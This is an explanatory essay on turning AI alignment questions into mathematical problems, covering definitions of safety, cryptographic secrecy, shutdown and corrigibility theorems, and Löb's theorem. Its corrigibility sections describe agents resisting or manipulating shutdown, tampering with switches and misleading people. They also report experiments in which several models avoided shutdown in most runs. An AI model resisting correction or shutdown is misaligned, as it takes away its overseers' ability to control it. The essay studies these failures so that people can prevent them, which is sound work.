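# Can questions about AI alignment be turned into mathematical problems that settle them?

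## What it means for a mathematical question to be well posed and to settle something

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee or test. Developers mostly judge alignment by experiment, putting a system in many situations and observing what it does. Experiments cover only the situations somebody thought to try. A theorem can cover every case of a given kind, so some researchers have tried to state parts of the alignment problem as theorems and conjectures. They have asked, for instance, whether a rational machine would let people switch it off, and whether a weak judge can learn the truth from two stronger debaters.

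A mathematical problem about alignment has to be both *well posed* and *decisive* for its solution to be worth much to people who worry about real AI systems. It is well posed if it is exact enough that someone could check a proof or disproof without further judgement about what the question meant. It is decisive if the answer would change what a researcher should believe or do about real systems. A disproof can be as decisive as a proof, since it can give researchers a reason to stop trying an approach. Many problems meet only one of these conditions.

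### The two tests

The strictest standard of exactness now available is a proof checked by a computer program. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because it takes too many steps for a person. The system most popular with mathematicians is Lean, a computer language for writing statements and proofs that a machine can check. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and its users have since built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

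In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate objects. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and only an attempted proof would fail. So a proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but human readers have to judge whether that statement is the one intended.

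The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function, with large consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, is clearly well posed. Mathlib contains a statement of it that experts have vetted. But it doesn't settle anything about alignment, because no developer would have had a reason to train or deploy a model differently if it had turned out to be false. When an AI system helped prove it in November 2026, people revised their views about AI because of the ability the system had shown. A proof of another equally difficult theorem would have had the same effect.

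*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, gives an example of the opposite failure, a decisive question that is not well posed. A company builds a content recommender to benefit its users. Whether it does benefit them is a decisive question, because if it doesn't, the company ought to change the product. But nobody has defined "benefit", so there is nothing to prove. The company instead measures the time users spend on the platform, and content that leaves them angry or addicted scores well because it holds their attention.

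Time on the platform is a *formal proxy*, a precise property that people study in place of an informal one that nobody has managed to define. Anyone who reasons from the proxy to the real thing relies on a *bridge assumption*, the claim that the formal statement describes the real system or goal it stands for. In Levine's case, the assumption is that users who stay longer are better off, and most people will see what is wrong with it once someone states it. A theorem cannot establish its own bridge assumption, because the assumption is partly about something outside mathematics. Support for it has to come from experiments, engineering knowledge, or argument about what the words mean.

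### Turning "this AI is safe" into an inequality

Suppose a developer would like to prove that an AI system is safe. A reasonable first attempt is to bound the probability of a catastrophic output on inputs drawn from some distribution D. Write M for the system, C for the set of catastrophic outputs and ε for a small number:

Pr[ M(x) ∈ C ] ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D.

This is already better than the English sentence, because it doesn't require perfect safety, which nobody expects, and the developer has to pick a number. If a system handles a billion inputs a day, an ε of one in a billion allows one catastrophe a day on average. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1%, ε has to be about 3 in 100 trillion, if failures are independent.

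Three terms in the formula are still unspecified. The first is "output". For a chatbot, that could be the text of a reply, but an agent that works on a computer for weeks takes thousands of actions, some of them harmless alone but harmful together, and it is unclear where one output stops. The second is D, the distribution of inputs the system will meet, which no one knows. It depends on who uses the system and what they want from it, whether anyone is attacking it, and, for an agent, what it did earlier. The third and most serious problem is "catastrophic". Whether a paragraph of chemistry is catastrophic depends on who reads it and what happens next, and neither can be read off the paragraph itself.

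The developer can fill all three gaps by choosing definitions. Let C be whatever a certain classifier program flags, let D be a fixed file of a million recorded prompts, and let the output be the first thousand words of the reply, with the system's random choices fixed in advance. The question is now well posed, and a computer could answer it by running every prompt. But the developer learns only how the classifier rates the system's outputs on those prompts. Concluding that "this AI is safe" requires three bridge assumptions: that the classifier flags everything that would be catastrophic, that future inputs resemble the recorded ones, and that any harm shows up within a thousand words. The second assumption fails if somebody attacks the system with prompts unlike those in the file.

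The formula has another defect that no choice of C or D fixes. It captures only the absence of one kind of harm, so a program that prints nothing will normally satisfy the inequality with ε equal to zero. Alignment also requires the system to do what people want from it.

This kind of trouble can arise even when every term is mathematical. Levine divides building an AI system into five stages (define the desired behaviour, measure it, train, test, deploy) and illustrates them with an imaginary tool for proving inequalities. Given some hypotheses and an inequality, the tool should return a machine-checkable proof or answer "unknown". Once deployed, it returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For example, the mathematician wants an inequality for all real numbers, but the tool proves it only for positive ones. The fault lies in the first stage, the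 definition of the desired behaviour.

Levine made up that tool, but something similar has happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never overstated what the code covered, but a reader who saw only that the proof had passed Lean would be wrong about what Lean had checked.

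A mathematician who knows Lean can usually catch such a mismatch by reading the statement, although this is getting harder. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. With enough patience, an expert can still compare those lines with a definition that geometers share, but there is no shared definition of "catastrophic" to use in the same way.

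### Definitions that survive pressure

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a standard for judging mathematical definitions of ideas in the essay *Why Agent Foundations?*. Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation the "True Name" of an idea if it still captures the idea when something optimises hard against the formulation. Wentworth first asked for a "precise" formulation, but changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected. This was an improvement, because a definition can be precise and still wrong. Robustness matters in practice for alignment because a proxy that tracks the real goal in ordinary cases may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

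Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. An engineer might require that the leaked signal have zero correlation with the signals inside the device. That condition is exact, but an adversary can still learn about the internal signals from a leak that meets it. Suppose the internal signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the leak is Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, yet anyone who picks up Y can tell whether X is 0.

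The better condition is zero mutual information. The mutual information of X and Y is the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. It equals zero exactly when the two signals are statistically independent; in the example it is about 0.92 bits. If it is zero, an adversary can learn nothing about X from Y, whatever method or computing power they use. This is a desirable property in a definition of safety, because the engineer doesn't have to guess which method the adversary will try.

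One reader of the essay pointed out that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information in a physical device from a finite number of measurements. Wentworth replied that small errors are tolerable as long as they stay small everywhere, and that the damage comes where a definition is no longer even roughly right. That seems a fair answer. Another reader's objection is harder to answer. The device may leak information through a channel no one thought to model, such as the vibration of its parts. The right definition protects against every use of the known channel but not against the unknown one. A True Name therefore solves the mathematical part of the problem, but part of the bridge assumption still has to be assumed.

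Wentworth uses physics to explain how to tell when a definition is the right one. People trust the modern concept of force largely because it relates reliably to mass and acceleration. In mathematics, the corresponding evidence is a proof that connects the new definition to others that people had independent reasons to care about. Some useful ideas may have no definition this good, and "what the user intends" may be one of them.

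### How cryptographers defined secrecy

At least one field, cryptography, has gone through this and now has a definition that nearly everyone in it uses. Around 1980, a cryptographer would have called an encryption method secure if nobody without the secret key could efficiently recover the message from its encrypted form. RSA, the best-known public-key method, rested on this idea. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, found the limits of this definition while thinking about how to play poker over the telephone, as MIT News recounts.

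*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) identified weaknesses in encryption that relies on a function being hard to invert. Such a function can be hard to invert on random numbers but easy on English sentences. It can also hide a message as a whole but reveal parts of it. This second weakness ruins a game of telephone poker if it lets a player work out the colour of a hidden card. Another researcher had already shown that an earlier telephone poker scheme leaked one bit about the cards. Any method that always encrypts the same message in the same way has a related flaw. An eavesdropper who suspects that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches.

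Their replacement was a single requirement. Whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, the eavesdropper could have computed without it. Textbooks now usually present this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the public key, chooses two messages of equal length.
2. A referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
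3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The method is secure if every attacker with realistic computing time wins with probability at most ½ + δ(k), where k is the key length and δ(k) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k. "Realistic" here means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. The game captures the informal idea because an attacker who could extract any feature of a message, such as the colour of a card, could win by choosing two messages that differ in that feature.

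Goldwasser and Micali also built a method that meets the requirement. It encrypts each bit separately, choosing at random among many possible encodings. The public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes. A 1 becomes a random perfect square in arithmetic modulo n, and a 0 becomes a random non-square of a kind that the usual quick test cannot distinguish from a square. With n = 21, for example, the numbers 1, 4 and 16 encode a 1, and 5, 17 and 20 encode a 0. Someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can decode at once, because the encodings of 1 leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and the encodings of 0 leave remainder 2. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to decode without the factors. The security proof shows that any attacker who wins noticeably more than half the time would yield an efficient method for telling such squares from non-squares. The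 difficulty of that task is still an assumption, as Goldwasser and Micali state openly.

Other cryptographers took up the new definition partly because the old one had visibly failed, while the new one came with a working example that did not fail. It also ended a kind of argument that could go on indefinitely. The blogger Pendleton (2013), writing when the pair won the Turing Award, notes that it did away with the habit of listing desired properties one by one. Windows on Theory (2013), a blog on theoretical computer science, stresses the definition's link to computational complexity, which gave cryptographers a stock of hard problems to build on. *Proofs Probable*, in Communications of the ACM, says that with this paper cryptographers "actually defined what they were doing". *Psst—It's The Definition*, an essay on the award, says the first version needed more work, and later cryptographers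 also gave the attacker stronger moves, such as asking for decryptions of other messages.

Encryption relies on a few familiar bridge assumptions: the key stays secret, the device does not leak information, and the attacker has limited computing power. Alignment researchers would welcome a similar list, but winning is harder to define in their case. Everything in the encryption game is a string of symbols or an algorithm, so the referee can tell who won without using judgement. In a game for alignment, somebody would have to define what counts as the system doing harm or failing to do what its user meant.

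### When proofs are cheap

A well-posed alignment problem is much less likely to remain unsolved for decades now than it was until recently. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems". In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes this as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system wrote in 11 days. For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to Hales.

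On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers put the statement alone in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. To know that the theorem is true, people had to read only the statement, which they could trust because experts had carefully reviewed it beforehand.

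An alignment researcher could now expect answers to many well-posed questions, perhaps within days. Posing a question well has become the scarcer skill. It was never trivial, even in pure mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who catalogued Erdős's problems on a website, often had to work out a sensible version of an ambiguous problem. The mathematician David Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the proof of one of his best results took a few pages, and that the hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

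Some people hope that AI systems will do this part as well. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that a system able to work through the Riemann hypothesis unsupervised might do the same for safety research. A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is anything for such research to find. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has a good way to test the relevant ability. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and expert referees passed a proof from at least one system for seven of the problems. They tested only proofs. They think the search for good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much, but they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well an AI system does it.

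## Whether a rational agent can be built to accept being switched off

Shutdown, the crudest way to correct a machine, was one of the first parts of alignment that researchers tried to define exactly. They want an agent that does its job well, shuts down when the people in charge ask, and doesn't try to influence whether they ask. This is hard because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so if it plans well enough it has a reason to protect its switch, even though nobody programmed it to care about survival. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that wanted to defect would only have to take control of the detonator or the person first.

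### Two utility functions and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the wish into a list of requirements and a small model. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. For the special case of a shutdown button, they look for a utility function U (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that ranks them by how much the agent prefers them) with five properties:

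1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It leads the agent to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals.

In the model, the agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Besides U_N, the programmers have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine the two is to score the agent by U_N if the programmers don't press the button and by U_S if they do.

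This fails because the agent will steer towards whichever case is worth more. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone yields 7 on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4), while lowering the chance of a press yields 8.5 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4). If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 15, while raising the chance of a press yields 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved that there is always a reward for shutting down low enough to make the agent discourage a press, and one high enough to make it encourage a press. Encouraging a press can be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something alarming to get people to press it.

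With a shutdown reward of exactly 10, this agent has no reason to interfere. But the value of normal work changes as the agent acts and learns, so a fixed reward won't stay right for long. Utility indifference, Armstrong's technique, recalculates it. If someone presses the button after a first action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Both cases now have the same expected value, so the expected utility of action a reduces to E[U_N | no press, a]. The probability of a press no longer appears, so the agent won't give up even a little utility to change it. The agent also shuts down when it should, because f doesn't depend on its second action.

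Two problems remain. The first is that the agent has no reason to make other machines obey the shutdown signal, because f makes up for any loss if the button is pressed. If it writes control software for heavy equipment on a building site, it will leave that feature out to save a moment's work. The second problem is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It values watching the coin at 5, but it values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the coin then lands heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. So the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever the news is bad, which violates the third property. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. The first problem looked harder to them, because the compensation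 that causes it also makes the agent indifferent to the button.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference works. The main one is a "bridging assumption" that an agent planning as if no shutdown request will come still leaves people alert and able to shut down both it and its subagents. This assumes that the building-site problem does not arise. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that a safety layer based on a similar idea works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. To rely on this proof, a developer would have to show that the real world belongs to that class.

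### An agent that is unsure what people want

An indifferent agent has no reason to disable its switch, but no reason to protect it either. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that would positively want people to keep control. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is u. It can act at once and bypass the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows u, allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative. The options are worth:

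- acting: E[u]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(u, 0)]

Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one.

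The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This is above zero until e reaches about 43%, so an unsure robot will defer even to a human who is often wrong. But if the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot will bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it will bypass any human who might make a mistake.

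Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off when the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action of value u, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to real differences in value. They don't regard every refusal to defer as a failure: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

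Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of the *Corrigibility* authors worked, objected that the uncertainty won't last. The 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains the dispute. Once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, it has nothing more to gain by deferring. If it learned the wrong thing, it will be confidently wrong, and that is when people most need the switch. This objection seems serious to me. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had partly anticipated it, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself. Designers can't simply make the robot permanently unsure, because a robot with too little confidence chooses badly among its options.

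Later versions of the game relax some of its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

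### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which properties would lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. The paper's theorems use nine premises in total. They concern preferences over *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over the ways the agent's life could go.

| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
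| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do next and values its present actions accordingly | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between things it values equally makes no difference to it | 1 |
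| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or values them exactly equally | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It cares only about its utility at each step and when shutdown comes | 3 |
| Patience | It will give up some utility now for enough extra utility later | 3 |

In the first theorem, the agent can tamper with the button without giving anything up. If it prefers to keep running, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers to shut down, it will try to cause one, because tampering changes only the odds of the two outcomes and, by Better Chances, the agent prefers higher odds of the outcome it prefers.

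An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would be safe, but the second theorem implies that such a lack of preference is rare. If the agent values X and Y equally, it must prefer anything better than X to both of them. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It could have a short life or a long one, with 0 to 5 discoveries in either. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

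The third theorem gives a reason to doubt that the effort of tampering would deter the agent. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. Then it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent will give up more, and an agent needs some patience to be much use.

A safe agent must break at least one premise. Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence, which leads to the problems already described. An agent that breaks Backward Induction can't think even one step ahead. Training an agent to dislike tampering looks more natural, but tampering includes misleading people, making threats, building decoy buttons and recruiting other agents. Thornley worries that training might produce a list of separate aversions, and nobody can yet inspect a system well enough to tell such a list from a general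 aversion to tampering.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the indifference to tampering is implausible. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying the request. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. On this view, the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. That is a fair limit on what the theorem proves, but Thornley is trying to protect people from agents whose training went wrong, and such an agent may not care enough about people's wishes. How often training goes wrong in this way is an empirical question.

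### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal is an agent that violates Completeness. The agent in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good one of them becomes. By Thornley's definition, the agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. People's preferences can be incomplete in a similar way. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

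The proof also assumes that a competent agent with no preference among several prizes won't give anything up to change their odds. So the agent won't give anything up to change the odds of a long or short life, which Thornley calls *neutrality*. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 10% chance of a long life, and makes 1 paperclip in a short life or 3 in a long one. If it resists, that chance rises to 90%, but it makes one fewer paperclip in either case. Resisting gives more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because that gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a long one. This is attractive because it works even though the developers gave the agent a terrible goal.

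Thornley answers several objections. One is that a trader can lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps until it pays for something it could have had free, which might push the agent to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Another objection is that the agent might resist shutdown at random, since it picks at random between lives of different lengths. Thornley replies that a competent agent never rules out any length entirely, so resisting shutdown and allowing it are both mixtures of the same lengths, and the agent then uses neutrality to choose between them.

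The argument also requires resisting shutdown to have a downside in the relevant sense, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, an agent might happen to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. Thornley regards this as an accident that people can guard against by installing several buttons. The case is harder if the agent would take surviving after resistance as a sign of its own power. It might then expect 10 paperclips from a long life in which it resisted and only 3 from one in which it didn't, so neutrality no longer settles the choice. Thornley argues that surviving with very little effort would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. That is plausible, but it's a prediction about what agents will believe and doesn't follow from the definition.

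Incomplete preferences also require a change to standard decision theory. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the usual Independence axiom conflicts with a condition called Negative Dominance when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. Thornley uses Negative Dominance to extend the proposal from single lives to lotteries, and so assumes only a weaker form of Independence.

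Thorstad's main complaint about the proposal is that it makes agents less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where reaching a button could extend the game. The agents became almost perfectly neutral and scored well on "usefulness", but that measure compares an agent with the best possible result for each game length, so it leaves out the coins an agent loses by not extending the game. In Thorstad's example, a neutral agent picks at random between a life of two steps and one of five, however many coins the longer life offers. Neutral agents can still invest. An agent following Thornley's full decision rule will choose $3 one step later over $1 now, despite a small chance of shutdown in between. But neutral agents will neglect useful work that depends on staying switched on.

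### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds obedience into the utility function, which is a weighted sum of five parts. In descending order of weight, they are deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game with partial information, an optimal agent always waits for approval and never lies or interferes with the switch.

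The agent does this even if the human makes mistakes, because the first part gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. So the theorem assumes that someone has already made the agent value deference above everything else. Under the rules of the game, shutdown also happens automatically once the human chooses it, so the agent can't ignore the decision. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible.

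Real agents would have to learn the five parts from data. Nayebi proves that, for a single round, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error. But this error includes the largest mistake in the learned utility over every possible history, whereas training normally reduces the average error on the training examples. A language model could have a very small average error and still go badly wrong on one unusual prompt.

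The result for many rounds is much more restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight the agent gives the next round's reward relative to this round's. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the next round little weight. Thornley's third theorem was about the downside of patience, and Nayebi's guarantee covers only agents with almost none. The bound also deteriorates quickly. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion. Nayebi concludes that only ordinary machine learning problems remain, but these conditions also leave a good deal of mathematics to do.

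### Whether the definitions agree, and whether they fit a language model

All these questions are well posed, but they concern different properties, so the theorems require different behavior from their agents. In the earlier example of the car with the toddler, a robot from the original off-switch game that is confident of the route would bypass the child's switch. A utility-indifferent agent would make no effort to keep the child away from the switch. Nayebi's agent would wait for the child's approval before acting.

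Researchers disagree on whether an agent may seek its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues forbid it. Thorstad drops that requirement because an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that it would press its shutdown button as soon as it could break out of an inner sandbox. The paper's attempted safety theorem assumes that the AI can do this before it acquires any dangerous ability, that its abilities don't jump suddenly, and that it actually pursues shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine approaches by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

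None of the theorems yet applies to a trained language model. They assume a known utility function or preferences with a stated structure. Developers don't write either into a language model, and whether anyone could infer them from its behaviour is a separate problem. In experiments so far, whether models resist shutdown has depended heavily on how their instructions are worded. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, leading models in 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models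 by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the apparent resistance in these tests may have come from unclear or conflicting instructions, which none of the formal models represents.

Thornley's definition is the easiest to test on a language model, because it refers only to choices. A tester can offer tasks of different lengths and check whether the model picks among them at random. Cullen and colleagues extend their training method to language models, judging by the title of their paper cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), a work on shutdown evaluations. A model that passed every such test would still meet only one premise of the proof. Its developers would also need evidence that it stays neutral outside the tests, and that resisting shutdown would have some drawback for it in the situations it meets.

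## Whether an agent can trust its own reasoning and that of a copy

Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdownable agent, among other things, to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. The same problem arises for any goal, because an AI system that designs its successor or rewrites its own code needs some reason to think that the result will still do what it is supposed to do. It can't check every decision in advance, since a successor is only worth building if it will handle cases its designer hasn't worked through. One obvious reason to trust the successor is that it reasons by the same reliable rules as its designer. But an agent may not be able to use those rules to prove that they are reliable, and a theorem from 1955 mostly settles whether it can.

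### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to encode proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about its own proofs even though it deals only with numbers. For any sentence φ there is another sentence, □φ, which means "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Write PA ⊢ φ for the claim that PA does prove φ. Martin Löb's theorem is:

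If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. This is odd, because anyone who trusts PA believes that implication for every φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the implication means that PA never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

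The proof is short. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "□ψ → φ".
2. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ. PA can also check the proof of ψ, so □ψ has a proof as well, and the two together give a proof of φ. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the assumption, PA therefore proves □ψ → φ.
4. But that is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ. Hence it proves □ψ, and by line 3 it proves φ.

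The theorem also holds for stronger systems that contain PA, so adding axioms doesn't get around it.

### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Imagine an agent that runs a dam and takes an action only if its proof system F proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same F. To approve the successor without reviewing its decisions one at a time, the agent has to prove in F, for every action a, that

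□safe(a) → safe(a).

By Löb's theorem, F then proves safe(a) for every a, including opening all the gates during a flood. So if F is right about safety, it can't prove for every action that a proof of safety in F implies the action is safe. The agent can prove that the successor's judgement is sound only for actions the agent could have proved safe itself. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* conclude that the agent has to do the work it wanted to delegate.

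This is the "Löbian obstacle" that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Their paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle applies equally to an agent's trust in its own future reasoning, since its future self is also a successor. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each generation then has less powerful axioms than the one before, so this approach is poorly suited to a machine that is supposed to improve itself.

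This is a clean mathematical result. Its relevance to real AI systems depends on the assumption that agents will use proofs to decide whether to approve their successors, and no AI developer currently works that way. AI systems already write much of the code for the next systems, and people test the result to decide whether to trust it.

### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

Some of the same researchers soon found that Löb's theorem helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which the players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the opponent does, so standard game theory predicts that both will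 defect in a single round.

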